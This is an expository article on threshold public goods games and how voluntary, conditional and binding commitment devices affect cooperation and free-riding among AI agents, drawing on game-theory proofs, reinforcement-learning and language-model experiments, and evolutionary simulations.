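# Voluntary commitment and cooperation among AI agents in threshold public goods games

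## The threshold public goods game and its free-riding problem

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute their own resources to something that benefits everyone in the group. Economists use the game to study why groups fail to provide things that every member wants, such as flood defences or cuts in carbon emissions. In the threshold version, the group gets the benefit only if enough members contribute. Researchers now also study AI agents in these games, because people have begun to let agents act for them in situations where several parties share an outcome. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) gives the examples of dividing a budget, sharing computing power and negotiating over common resources.

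Cooperation among AI agents in such games, including whether it helps if they can voluntarily commit beforehand, depends a good deal on the exact rules, especially on whether the game has a threshold.

### Linear and threshold games

In a linear public goods game, every contribution adds the same amount to the shared benefit, and no minimum total is required. For example, in a group of five agents, a contribution might cost 3 and give 2 to each agent, including the contributor. The group receives 10 in total, but the contributor gets back only 2 of the 3 it paid, so contributing leaves it 1 worse off whatever the other four do. Each agent therefore does better by keeping its money, even though each would end with 7 if all five contributed and 0 if none did.

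Free-riding means taking the shared benefit while leaving the cost to others. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium when no agent can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. The linear game above has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which nobody contributes.

In a threshold public goods game, a group gets a benefit only if total contributions, or the number of contributors, reach a set level called the provision threshold. Contributions above the threshold do not increase the benefit. In the standard model, from *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984), each group member either makes one fixed contribution or contributes nothing.

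Papers use the term "public goods game" for different games. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), a paper on agreements that players make before the game, reserves the term for games with a threshold. It treats the version without a threshold as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating whatever the others do. Many other authors use "public goods game" for the linear version, so a reader comparing two studies has to check the payoffs.

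In the threshold game, a contribution has an effect only if it decides whether the group meets the threshold, whereas in the linear game every contribution has the same effect. An agent whose contribution is decisive is called pivotal. Whether an agent should contribute therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Five agents, of whom three must contribute

Suppose at least three of five agents must contribute for all five to receive a benefit worth 10 each. Contributing costs 3, with no refund. Welfare here means the sum of all five payoffs after costs.

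| Contributors | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each other agent | Welfare | Who would gain by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | nobody |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | the contributor |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | −6 | everybody |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 41 | nobody |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 38 | the contributors |
| 5 | 7 | – | 35 | the contributors |

If agents choose with certainty, two kinds of outcome are stable. When nobody contributes, a lone contributor would pay 3 and get nothing for it. When exactly three contribute, each of them is pivotal and would drop from 7 to 0 by stopping, while the other two already have 10 and would lose 3 by joining. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that, in general, the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium, unlike in the linear game, where the best outcome for the group is never stable.

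More cooperation can also reduce welfare. The group has 35 when five members contribute, compared with 41 when three do, because two of the five payments add no benefit. A high contribution rate is therefore weak evidence that a group is doing well.

There are ten ways to pick three agents out of five, and each agent would rather be one of the two who stay out. If agents can choose how much to give, there are even more ways to meet the threshold. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes a two-player experiment with a recycling task in which every split of the work that exactly meets the threshold is an equilibrium. Only one of those splits is equal, with each player correctly recycling 42 items. Both players contributing nothing is also an equilibrium.

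Agents that can talk or that have different roles may be able to settle who contributes. Identical agents without such cues have no way to do this, so game theorists look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every agent contributes with the same probability p. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) analyses the threshold game this way, and its method gives the solution for the five agents.

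An agent is pivotal if exactly two of the other four contribute. There are six ways to choose those two, so the probability is 6p²(1−p)². An agent will leave its choice to chance only if both options are equally good, which means that the expected gain from being pivotal must equal the cost:

10 × 6p²(1−p)² = 3

Hence p(1−p) is the square root of 0.05, about 0.224, and p is about 0.34 or 0.66. At 0.34, the group gets the benefit with probability 0.22 and expected welfare is about 5.7. At 0.66, the probability is 0.78 and expected welfare is about 29.3. Even the higher welfare is far below 41, because sometimes too few agents contribute and sometimes too many.

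These two equilibria respond differently to small disturbances. Suppose agents drift towards whichever choice currently earns more. If the contribution rate rises slightly above 0.34, each agent is more likely to be pivotal, so contributing earns more than not contributing and the rate keeps climbing. If the rate falls slightly below 0.34, it sinks to zero. Around 0.66, extra contributors make each one less likely to be pivotal, so the rate returns to 0.66. This makes 0.34 a tipping point between a group in which nobody contributes and one in which each agent contributes about two times in three. Nöldeke and Peña note that this holds for threshold games generally, whenever the two mixed equilibria exist.

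Symmetric equilibria in which agents sometimes contribute do not always exist. With five agents and a threshold of three, an agent's chance of being pivotal peaks at 0.375, when each agent contributes with probability p = 1/2. If contributing cost more than 3.75, universal free-riding would be the only symmetric equilibrium.

Nöldeke and Peña proved that, for a fixed threshold and cost, adding members lowers both the expected payoff and the chance of success in the best symmetric equilibrium. By their formulas, ten agents in the example would succeed with a probability of about 0.48, compared with 0.78 for five. With twelve agents, both mixed equilibria disappear, although three contributors would still be enough. These equilibria would exist in groups of any size if the cost were 2.7 or less. But if the threshold rises in proportion to group size, they eventually disappear as the group grows,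 whatever the cost.

### Fear of paying for nothing, and the temptation to let others pay

In the example, an agent gains from contributing only if exactly two others contribute, which raises its payoff from 0 to 7. If fewer than two others contribute, the group fails and the agent loses its 3. If three or four others contribute, the group would have succeeded anyway, so the agent again loses 3 by contributing. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, describe both obstacles to contributing: selfish players see that they can free-ride on others' contributions, and that they will lose their own if the effort fails.

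In the mixed equilibrium at p = 0.34, a contribution has a 0.59 probability of being wasted because the group still misses the threshold, and a 0.11 probability of being unnecessary because the others reach it anyway. At p = 0.66, the two probabilities are reversed. Fear of wasting a contribution is therefore the main obstacle in groups that cooperate little, while the temptation to free-ride is the main obstacle in groups that cooperate often.

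Refunding contributions whenever the group misses the threshold removes the fear of contributing in vain, but not the incentive to free-ride. An agent weighs a gain of 7 when exactly two others contribute against a loss of 3 when three or four do, and these balance at a single contribution probability, p ≈ 0.69. There is no longer a tipping point, so even a small rate of contribution tends to grow. But the probability of success rises only to 0.83 and welfare to about 31.8, still about 9 short of the best outcome. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved more generally that for every mixed equilibrium without a refund, there is one with a refund that has more expected contributors.

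If there is instead no refund, and agents who stay out must pay 3 whenever the group succeeds, the temptation to free-ride disappears and contribution by all five becomes an equilibrium. However, universal free-riding remains stable and the tipping point falls only from 0.34 to 0.31, so a group that starts out pessimistic continues to free-ride. Each remedy barely affects the obstacle that the other addresses.

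Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, call these two motives greed and fear. To separate their effects, they had 12 groups of five people play three versions of a threshold game. Kurzban et al. (2001) point out that some authors also use "fear" for the worry that others will not contribute, so that one ends up giving more than one's share. Here it means only the fear of contributing toward a benefit that never arrives.

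Both obstacles come from not knowing what the others will do. If the five agents decided one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, the last would contribute if and only if exactly two had already contributed. The earlier agents can foresee this and reason backwards, so the first two would stay out and the last three would contribute, which gives the efficient 41. In *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, Erev and Rapoport (1990) tested this threshold of three contributors out of five and found that people solved the dilemma significantly less often when they decided simultaneously and in private than when they took turns.

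All this assumes that the agents know where the threshold lies. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which knowing the danger threshold made collective action almost certain, even when players were unsure how bad it would be to cross it. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was, because that uncertainty turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

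### The collective-risk game

Many of the experiments with AI agents use a longer threshold game about avoiding a loss. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game for human players. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and then everyone sees the contributions. The target is 120 units, half of what the group starts with. If the pool reaches the target, the players keep whatever they have not contributed. Otherwise, they lose all of it with probability p. Contributions are not refunded in either case.

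In the original experiment, the units were euros and p was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a group that succeeded also paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

The risk p takes the place of the benefit of 10 in the earlier example. A player who has given nothing loses 40p on average if the group fails, and an equal share of the target costs 20. The two amounts are equal at p = 1/2. Huynh and colleagues prove that this is the exact dividing line for players who care only about their average earnings. They prove it for every p below 1 by working through the three possible outcomes.

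- The group misses the target. Any player who gave something would have done better to give nothing, so the only stable case is the one in which all six give nothing. It is stable at every level of risk, because one player can raise the pool to 40 at most.
- The group overshoots. Some player could have given 2 less without putting the target at risk, so this is never stable.
- The group lands exactly on 120. A player who gave x keeps 40 − x. Its best alternative is to give nothing and let the group fail, which is worth 40(1−p) on average. It therefore sticks to its contribution only if x is at most 40p.

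Six players who each give at most 40p can raise at most 240p, so they can reach 120 only if p is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2, everyone must give 20. At higher risk, each player will give more if needed, and quite unequal splits become stable. With p = 0.9, a player will give up to 36, so three players might give 36 each, a fourth 12, and the other two nothing.

Huynh and colleagues show that spreading the payments over ten rounds does not change the list of possible totals for strategies that involve no chance, including those that react to earlier rounds. They do not claim that each player would still want to follow its plan after someone departed from it, which is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. The analysis changes at p = 1, because a failed group keeps nothing and its members have no reason to prefer one contribution over another.

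The same point, p = 0.5, determines whether reaching the target makes the group better off. At p = 0.9, a group that gives nothing expects to keep 24 of its 240 units, while one that just reaches the target keeps 120. At p = 0.1, a group that gives nothing expects to keep 216 units, so reaching the target leaves it with 96 fewer on average. A study that reports only how often groups reach the target will therefore count a loss in welfare as a good result when p is below one half.

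Players are still tempted to give less even when reaching the target is best for everyone. For any p below 1, the player who gives less than another in the same group ends up with more on average, whether or not the group reaches the target, because both face the same pool and the same lottery. A process that copies the highest earner within a single group will therefore favour low contributors, even if they cause the group to miss the target.

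### Two kinds of AI agent, and two kinds of promise

Most of the AI agents in this research are of two types. One type, the reinforcement learner, is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. It develops its strategy over thousands of plays and needs no description of the game. The researcher sets its goal by choosing the reward.

A language-model agent is a text-generating model that receives the rules in writing and replies with a move. In the experiment of Huynh and colleagues, each agent got a fresh prompt every round and had no memory of earlier ones. The prompt listed the rules, the agent's remaining money and every player's past contributions, but the agent had to add up the total itself. The program took the move from the last line of the reply. The agent's earnings did not change the model, and the standard prompt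 did not give it a goal, so there is little reason to assume that such an agent plays a Nash equilibrium. Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every risk above zero. Many of these tests use self-play, in which all players are copies of one model. In self-play, an agent that weighs the risk can be indistinguishable from one that always contributes an equal share.

Either type of agent may be able to announce its choice beforehand. A promise is only a message. If an agent in the five-agent example promises to contribute and then sees that three others will do so anyway, it still saves 3 by breaking its promise. A binding commitment is a promise that some device enforces, either by removing the option not to contribute or by penalizing it. In the example, any penalty above 3 makes contributing the better choice for a committed agent, whatever the others do.

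A commitment of this sort removes an agent's temptation to free-ride but increases its risk of contributing to a good that is never provided. A conditional commitment, which takes effect only if others commit too, can reduce that risk. The participation threshold is the number of agents who must commit before any of them is bound. It may differ from the provision threshold. For example, a device could require five agents to commit even if three contributions would be enough to provide the good. Some devices use a mediator, a third party that acts for the agents who choose to let it decide for them.

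A commitment is voluntary if each agent can refuse it and still play the game without being bound by it. An agent may therefore decline to sign in the hope that enough others will, so the free-riding problem arises again when agents decide whether to sign.

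## What game theory proves about voluntary commitment

Who has to agree to a commitment and what makes it take effect determine whether it solves the free-riding problem or only moves it to the moment of signing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts commitments along these lines. A commitment is unilateral if an agent can make it alone, and multilateral if it needs the consent of several parties, as a legal contract does. It is unconditional if it fixes what the agent will do, and conditional if that depends on what others do or on some event.

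### Unconditional and conditional promises

The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters whether a commitment is conditional. In a version from *Preplay Losing Contracts*, two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other player gets 1. Suppose the first player binds itself to cooperate whatever happens. The second player then gets 10 for cooperating and 11 for defecting, so it defects and leaves the first with 1. Suppose instead that the first player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the second does. The second player then gets 10 for cooperating and 6 for defecting, so it cooperates.

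Dafoe and colleagues note that unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because any action that is hard to reverse is enough. Conditional commitments are harder for an agent to make alone, since it must commit to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. But several unilateral conditional commitments can together form a multilateral one. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, US states commit to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

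In a threshold game, even an unconditional promise can change what the others do. In the earlier example with five agents, the group needs three contributors, contributing costs 3, and success gives each agent 10. If two agents bind themselves to contribute, the other three need only one contributor among them, so it is no longer stable for all three to stay out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of the three contributes with probability 0.45, the group succeeds with probability 0.84, and expected welfare is about 31.7. But the two leaders expect about 5.4 each and the other three expect 7, so every agent would rather let others commit first. With only one leader, it is still stable for the other four to stay out, because none of them can reach the threshold alone.

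### A pledge that takes effect at three signatures

Suppose instead that each agent can sign a pledge that binds its signers to contribute once at least three have signed. If fewer sign, nobody has to pay, and nobody contributes. The pledge therefore works like a refund, and in the symmetric equilibrium the gain of 7 from a pivotal signature balances the loss of 3 from an unnecessary one:

7 × 6p²(1−p)² = 3 × [4p³(1−p) + p⁴]

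As with the refund, p is about 0.69, the group succeeds with probability 0.83, expected welfare is about 31.8, and there is no tipping point. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium only because a lone signer gains nothing by signing, and any chance that two others will sign, however small, makes signing worthwhile. Agents are still tempted to free-ride, because one that expects three others to sign saves 3 by refusing.

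A higher participation threshold reduces this temptation, because it leaves fewer cases in which the pledge takes effect without a given agent.

| Signatures needed | Probability that each agent signs | Probability of success | Expected welfare | Welfare if exactly that many sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 31.8 | 41 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33.3 | 38 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 35 | 35 |

If all five agents must sign, none can free-ride on the pledge. The group makes two more contributions than it needs in exchange for certainty. But one mistaken refusal cancels the pledge. If agents sometimes fail to sign by accident, each must sign at least 98 per cent of the time for the five-signature pledge to do better than the three-signature one.

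Whether an agent gains by refusing also depends on how the others respond. An agent that signs the five-signature pledge along with everyone else gets 7. If it refuses and the others all respond by contributing nothing, it gets 0. If the group instead returns to the better mixed equilibrium of the original game, in which each agent contributes about two times in three, its expected payoff is about 5.9. Signing is better in both cases. But if three of the other four contribute anyway, the agent gets 10 by refusing, which is more than it would get by signing.

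The other four have a good reason to do this, because any three of them can sign a new pledge and get 7 each, the same as they would have got from the five-signature pledge. The threat that sustains unanimity is therefore credible only if the agents cannot write a second contract or have committed in advance not to.

Signing the three-signature pledge also depends on what agents expect to happen if it fails. If they expect to fall back on the better mixed equilibrium, they lose little when the pledge fails, and each signs with probability 0.34 instead of 0.69. Expected welfare stays almost the same, at about 31.6. A low signing rate in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that a commitment device has failed, unless the researchers also report what the unbound agents did.

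### Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

Economists call this kind of pledge an assurance contract. People promise to pay if enough others do, and owe nothing otherwise. Mark Bagnoli and Bart Lipman analysed the idea in 1989. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates it with a town that must build a dike against a flood. A townsman gets 900 if he and the others build, 950 if he stays at home while they build, and −100 if he works on a dike that ends up too low. The mayor first announces that work will start only if enough people turn up. That replaces the −100 with 0, but a townsman still gets 950 if he stays at home while the others build.

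The mayor then announces that work will start only if everyone agrees to help. Staying at home now gives a payoff of 0, and universal agreement is an equilibrium, but there are many other equilibria, and the town floods in all of them. If agreeing lowers a person's payoff even slightly, for example because they have to walk to the town hall, Tabarrok finds that only two equilibria remain, one in which everybody agrees and one in which nobody does. Similarly, in the five-agent example, if signing the three-signature pledge lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 whether or not the pledge takes effect, universal refusal becomes properly stable again. The new tipping point is low, at a signing rate of about 5 per cent.

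Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur offers a deal to N agents. If at least K of them accept, each accepter pays a price S and the entrepreneur produces the good. If fewer accept, the entrepreneur pays each accepter a bonus F. Tabarrok claims that accepting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. The payoffs below use the five-agent example with a price of 3 and a bonus of 1.

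| Other agents who accept | Accept, if 3 must accept | Refuse, if 3 must accept | Accept, if 5 must accept | Refuse, if 5 must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Accepting is a dominant strategy when all five agents must accept. When three are enough, an agent that expects three others to accept does better to refuse. Tabarrok proves dominance only for K = N, where every agent must accept, or for any threshold K if the entrepreneur can prevent free-riding by keeping refusers from using the good, as with a toll bridge.

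When K is below N, the contract still prevents universal refusal from being an equilibrium, because a lone accepter would collect the bonus. In every equilibrium where no agent randomizes, exactly K agents accept and the entrepreneur produces the good, provided that the price is no more than the good is worth to each agent. The contract does not determine which agents accept. If the five agents cannot coordinate on that, a bonus of 1 raises each agent's probability of accepting only from 0.69 to 0.70, because a bonus paid on failure gives little incentive to an agent worried about paying unnecessarily.

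*Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017), Tabarrok's explanation of the contract for general readers, gives the example of a donor who pays $80 for a good worth $100. The donor knows he will get nothing unless he donates, so he gains $20 by giving. This reasoning applies only if his refusal would make the contract fail.

If contributions are money, requiring everyone to accept need not waste anything. In the example, three contributions of 3 cover the cost of the good, so an entrepreneur could charge all five agents 1.8 each, and welfare would be 41. Tabarrok's entrepreneur would rather charge each agent almost the full 10, leaving them with nearly nothing. Tabarrok argues that competition between entrepreneurs would push the price down to an equal share of the cost.

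The dominance result also assumes that the entrepreneur knows what the good is worth to each agent. If each agent's value is private and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the most profitable contract requires about half the agents to accept and succeeds only half the time. Tabarrok derives this for a good that costs nothing to produce, so every failure is a pure loss. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts are unlikely to raise large sums, mainly because this kind of uncertainty makes it hard to identify many people who all value a good above some minimum. The post suggests that advanced AI might do better by predicting what agents want or reading their code. Tabarrok remains confident, and writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses have worked in his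 laboratory experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, studied what players could achieve with a rich enough choice of conditional commitments. Such commitments can be circular. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. To avoid this problem, each player in their model chooses a commitment device that responds to the other player's device rather than to the action it produces.

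They give the example of a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, two spouses with flexible lawyers get 10 each. If one of them switches to a tough lawyer or fights alone, that spouse gets 6.

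The theorem extends this to every two-player game with a finite number of actions. Kalai and colleagues construct a set of devices with which the players can reach any feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs in equilibrium. A pair is feasible if the players could reach it by coordinating their actions, using a lottery if necessary. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself when the other player tries to minimize that amount. The devices are strictly voluntary, in that a player can always decline them and choose any ordinary action. The other player's device can detect the refusal but not the action that will follow.

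In the proof, each player submits a plan (a lottery over combinations of actions), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, the device adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw a combination from the lottery. If one player picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the draw. If the plans differ, or if a player declines, both fallback actions apply. Each player chooses its fallback to hold down the other's payoff, so neither can gain by submitting a different plan.

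Kalai and colleagues note that the same technique works for more than two players if those who punish can coordinate. Punishment is simple in the five-agent game, because an agent can get no more than 0 when the other four contribute nothing. Any feasible set of payoffs in which nobody gets less than 0 can therefore be reached in equilibrium with some choice of devices. One such equilibrium reaches the full total of 41 and gives each agent the same expected payoff, 8.2. Each agent submits a digit from 0 to 9, and the last digit of the sum determines which of the ten possible trios contributes. An agent that declines to take part gets 0.

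But the theorem also covers equilibria in which all five contribute, the same three always contribute, or nobody does. It proves that voluntary commitment can support the best outcome, but gives no reason to expect that outcome over the others. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria need a high degree of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They suggest that non-binding talk beforehand would usually be enough to coordinate the players.

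For software agents, a program can serve as a commitment device. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a proposal by Moshe Tennenholtz in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, but the program defects against one that differs only by a blank line. More robust programs exist, and DiGiovanni and Clifton extend one of them to more than two players. They describe the mutual transparency these programs require as beyond the systems of 2022.

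Private information narrows what commitment can achieve. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), conditional commitments then support only those individually rational outcomes in which no player would gain by acting as if its private information were different. DiGiovanni and Clifton remove this restriction with commitment devices that reveal a player's information only to players whose devices meet set conditions. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country can safely admit them only if the other side has committed not to attack that point.

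### The conditional commitment mechanism

Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose a device that does not need identical submissions. It has three steps:

1. Each player submits a rule that gives the least it will do for every combination of actions by the others. A player may not offer less when the others do more.
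2. The mechanism computes the largest combination of actions in which nobody does more than their own rule offers, given what the others do.
3. Each player must do at least its part of that combination.

In their example, country A offers to cut emissions by one gigatonne for every two cut globally, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the global total is at least 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 add up to 34, which meets all four countries' conditions, so these cuts become binding. If D withdraws, the remaining offers add up to only 26. B and C no longer have to act, A has no cuts to match, and total cuts fall to zero. Every country is therefore pivotal, even though the offers don't specify a minimum number of members.

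In earlier work, Heitzig proved that the mechanism's strong Nash equilibria lead to exactly the core outcomes of the original game if the players' preferences meet certain monotonicity conditions. An equilibrium is strong if no group of players can gain by changing their choices together. An outcome is in the core if no group could do better by breaking away. This result guarantees more than the folk theorem does because it excludes wasteful equilibria, but it applies only if groups can coordinate.

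The second step can make offers unstable in a game with a fixed threshold. If all five agents in the running example offer to contribute when at least two others do, the largest combination has all five contributing. Any one of them could then get 10 instead of 7 by withdrawing its offer. The offers are stable if three agents make them and the other two offer nothing, but the group still has to settle which three.

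Heitzig and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learners would find the good equilibria. Their simplest test had two players and no threshold. Benefits rose linearly with each player's emissions cuts, and costs rose with the square of those cuts. Without commitments, each player cuts emissions by 30 per cent and the two earn 1.442 in total. Their highest possible total is 1.496, which they earn if each cuts by 60 per cent. They could reach this at once if each offered to cut by 60 per cent on condition that the average cut was 60 per cent. The learners ended up with a total of about 1.47, roughly halfway between the two.

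The learners also sometimes cut emissions by more than was optimal. Because the mechanism always picks the largest workable combination, adding a more modest offer has no effect until the player removes the ambitious one, and removing it too early can make the agreement collapse. A variant in which players ranked their offers helped somewhat when there were few of them. Rewarding the learners for the group's earnings early in training made no significant difference.

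Heitzig and colleagues suspect the learning algorithm, which a competition's organisers had supplied. The difficulty may also be more general, because a better offer benefits a player only after the others have learned to respond to it. A learner that treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings therefore has little reason to make one. In Heitzig's earlier simulations, players with a much simpler learning rule did converge to the core. Learners thus don't always find an equilibrium that a rational player can work out, which is why experiments matter, whether on Markov commitment games for reinforcement learners or on contracts for language models.

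### Losing contracts

The contracts in *Preplay Losing Contracts* leave players free to defect but make them give up part of their payoff if they do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 6 reduces the defector's payoff from 11 to 5 when the other player cooperates, and from 6 to 0 when both defect. Cooperating is then better in either case, so neither player incurs the penalty.

The penalty for defecting must not go to another player, because a coalition could share it. In one three-player example, the players get 7, 7 and 11 if all cooperate. If the first player alone defects, it gets 16 and the others get 5 and 3. To deter itself, the first player promises to pay the second 10 if it defects, which would leave it with 6 and the second player with 15. But the second player can then offer the first 4 to defect. They end up with 10 and 11 instead of 7 each, at the third player's expense.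 If the penalty were destroyed instead, the two would have no gain to share.

The paper extends the result to public goods games with a threshold, where players get their contributions back if the group falls short and contributions above the threshold improve the good. Once the group has reached the threshold, any two players must do better when both increase their contributions than when neither does. In the standard linear formula, this means the multiplier on contributions must exceed half the number of players. Under these conditions, contribution by everyone becomes a strong Nash equilibrium. For signing to be the best choice regardless of who else signs, the contract must require every player's signature, and the same condition applies to Tabarrok's bonus.

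This theorem does not cover the five-agent game, because contributions beyond the third add nothing. A losing contract would still change behaviour there, but it would lead agents to make unnecessary contributions. With a penalty of 4, all five signers would contribute, for a welfare of 35. Three contributors would produce a welfare of 41 without penalties, but under the contract the two signers who stayed out would destroy 8 in penalties, reducing welfare to 33.

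### Enforcement, unknown thresholds and who pays

All these proofs assume that enforcement is free and reliable. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations, and a losing contract needs an outside party that can collect the penalties and keep them from the other players. The three-signature pledge raises expected welfare by 31.8 if the group would otherwise contribute nothing, but by only about 2.6 if it would otherwise reach the better mixed equilibrium. In the second case, a commitment device that costs each of the five agents more than about 0.5 would leave the group worse off. Unreliable enforcement can also remove the incentive to comply, because a fine of 4 outweighs the 3 saved by defecting only if defectors are fined more than three-quarters of the time.

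Uncertainty about the provision threshold changes which contract is best. If the number of contributors needed is equally likely to be three, four or five, expected welfare is about 7.7 with three contributors, 21.3 with four and 35 with five. The two contributions that were wasteful when everyone knew the threshold now raise the chance of meeting it, so the best available contract requires all five signatures. Under this contract, each agent also knows that the agreement fails without its signature, even if it does not know whether its contribution is needed to provide the good. In principle, this could prevent the collapse of cooperation that experiments on climate negotiations found when players did not know the threshold.

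If the threshold is known and contributions cannot be divided, the hardest question is who contributes. A contract that named three of the five agents and took effect only if all three signed would give a total welfare of 41. Each of the three would get 7 by signing and could expect 0 otherwise. But the two agents left out would get 10, so each agent would prefer a contract that named the others. Choosing the three by lottery is fairer, and every agent should accept this if the alternative is failure. But the agents have to be bound by the lottery before the draw, because afterwards the three chosen would each prefer another draw.

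Agents can also use commitment devices to free-ride. If two agents irrevocably commit not to contribute, the other three are all pivotal, and their best response is to sign a pledge among themselves and contribute. The two who committed first get 10 each. If three agents make this commitment at the same time, the group can no longer reach the threshold, and everyone gets 0.

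## Evolutionary simulations of agents that commit

The proofs show which commitments would be stable once every agent used them, but not how agents would come to use them. To study that, researchers simulate populations of agents that follow fixed strategies without reasoning about the game. Agents tend to copy those that earn more, so a commitment spreads if the agents that use it earn more than the others.

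### How the simulations work

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2017), in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, simulate 100 agents that play a linear public goods game in random groups of five. An agent's score is its average payoff over the groups it might land in. At each step, one agent compares its score with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

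1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the other agent earns and β is the strength of selection. With their β of 0.25, an agent copies one that earns 1 more with a probability of only 0.56, so chance plays a large part.

Occasionally an agent mutates, picking a strategy at random instead of copying. Han and colleagues assume mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The population therefore moves between states in which all agents use the same strategy, and the result is the share of time it spends in each. A strategy that starts with a single mutant and has no advantage would take over one time in 100.

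They also use a test that needs no simulation. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B if a single A is more likely to take over a population of Bs than a single B is to take over a population of As. In a large population, this is true when an A's payoffs, added up over every possible mix of As and Bs within a group, exceed the same total for a B.

### Who pays for arranging the commitment

Each contribution in this game costs 1. The group's contributions are multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all five members. With r = 3, a contribution returns 0.6 to each member, so the contributor loses 0.4 by making it.

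Before the game, any agent can propose that everyone commit to contribute. The proposers share a cost ε for arranging this. They play only if at least F members accept, counting themselves, and otherwise everyone gets 0. An agent that accepts and then fails to contribute pays a penalty δ, which the proposers share. Proposers compete with four other strategies:

- Unconditional contributors accept any proposal and always contribute, but never propose.
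- Defectors never accept and never contribute.
- Fake committers accept and then do not contribute.
- Commitment free-riders accept and contribute if someone else proposes, and defect if nobody does.

Unconditional contributors and commitment free-riders pay their share of the public good but leave others to pay for the agreement. This is called second-order free-riding.

When r = 3, each member of a group made up entirely of proposers earns 2 before the cost of arranging the commitment, ε, while members of an all-defector group earn nothing. In a mixed group that goes ahead, each proposer earns 1 less than each defector. If three acceptances are enough, mixed groups with three or four proposers go ahead, and the two losses of 1 cancel the gain of 2, leaving nothing to cover ε. If four acceptances are needed, only mixed groups with four proposers go ahead, and proposers keep a margin of 1.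 The table gives the highest ε at which proposers are risk-dominant over defectors, calculated with Han and colleagues' formula.

| Acceptances needed | Highest ε if r = 3 | Highest ε if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | none |
| 3 | none | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |

Agents that considered whether their own signature was pivotal would need fewer signatures than imitators do. With r = 3, two contributors get back 1.2 each for the 1 they contribute, so each would gain by signing a two-signature pledge if nobody else was going to contribute. But the three outsiders would also get 1.2 each without contributing anything, so imitators, who copy whoever earns more, would copy the outsiders.

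The limit on ε against commitment free-riders is 0.88 for r = 3 and 1.31 for r = 4, regardless of the participation threshold. This is the tighter limit when the group requires four or five acceptances. A strict participation threshold can therefore deal with agents that refuse to contribute, but not with those that contribute and let others pay for the agreement.

Fake committers are easier to handle. With r = 3 and ε = 0.5, proposers are risk-dominant over them if the penalty is at least 0.30, which is less than the 0.40 a fake committer saves by not contributing. This is enough because the penalty also raises the proposers' earnings. Raising it further brought no notable improvement. Paying penalties to other players is safe here, unlike in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, because these agents cannot form coalitions.

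In the simulations, cooperation was more common when r was high and the arrangement cost ε was low. The most successful proposers required more acceptances when r was low or ε was high. The population never settled. Unconditional contributors displaced proposers because they avoided the arrangement cost, defectors then displaced the unconditional contributors, and proposers then displaced the defectors.

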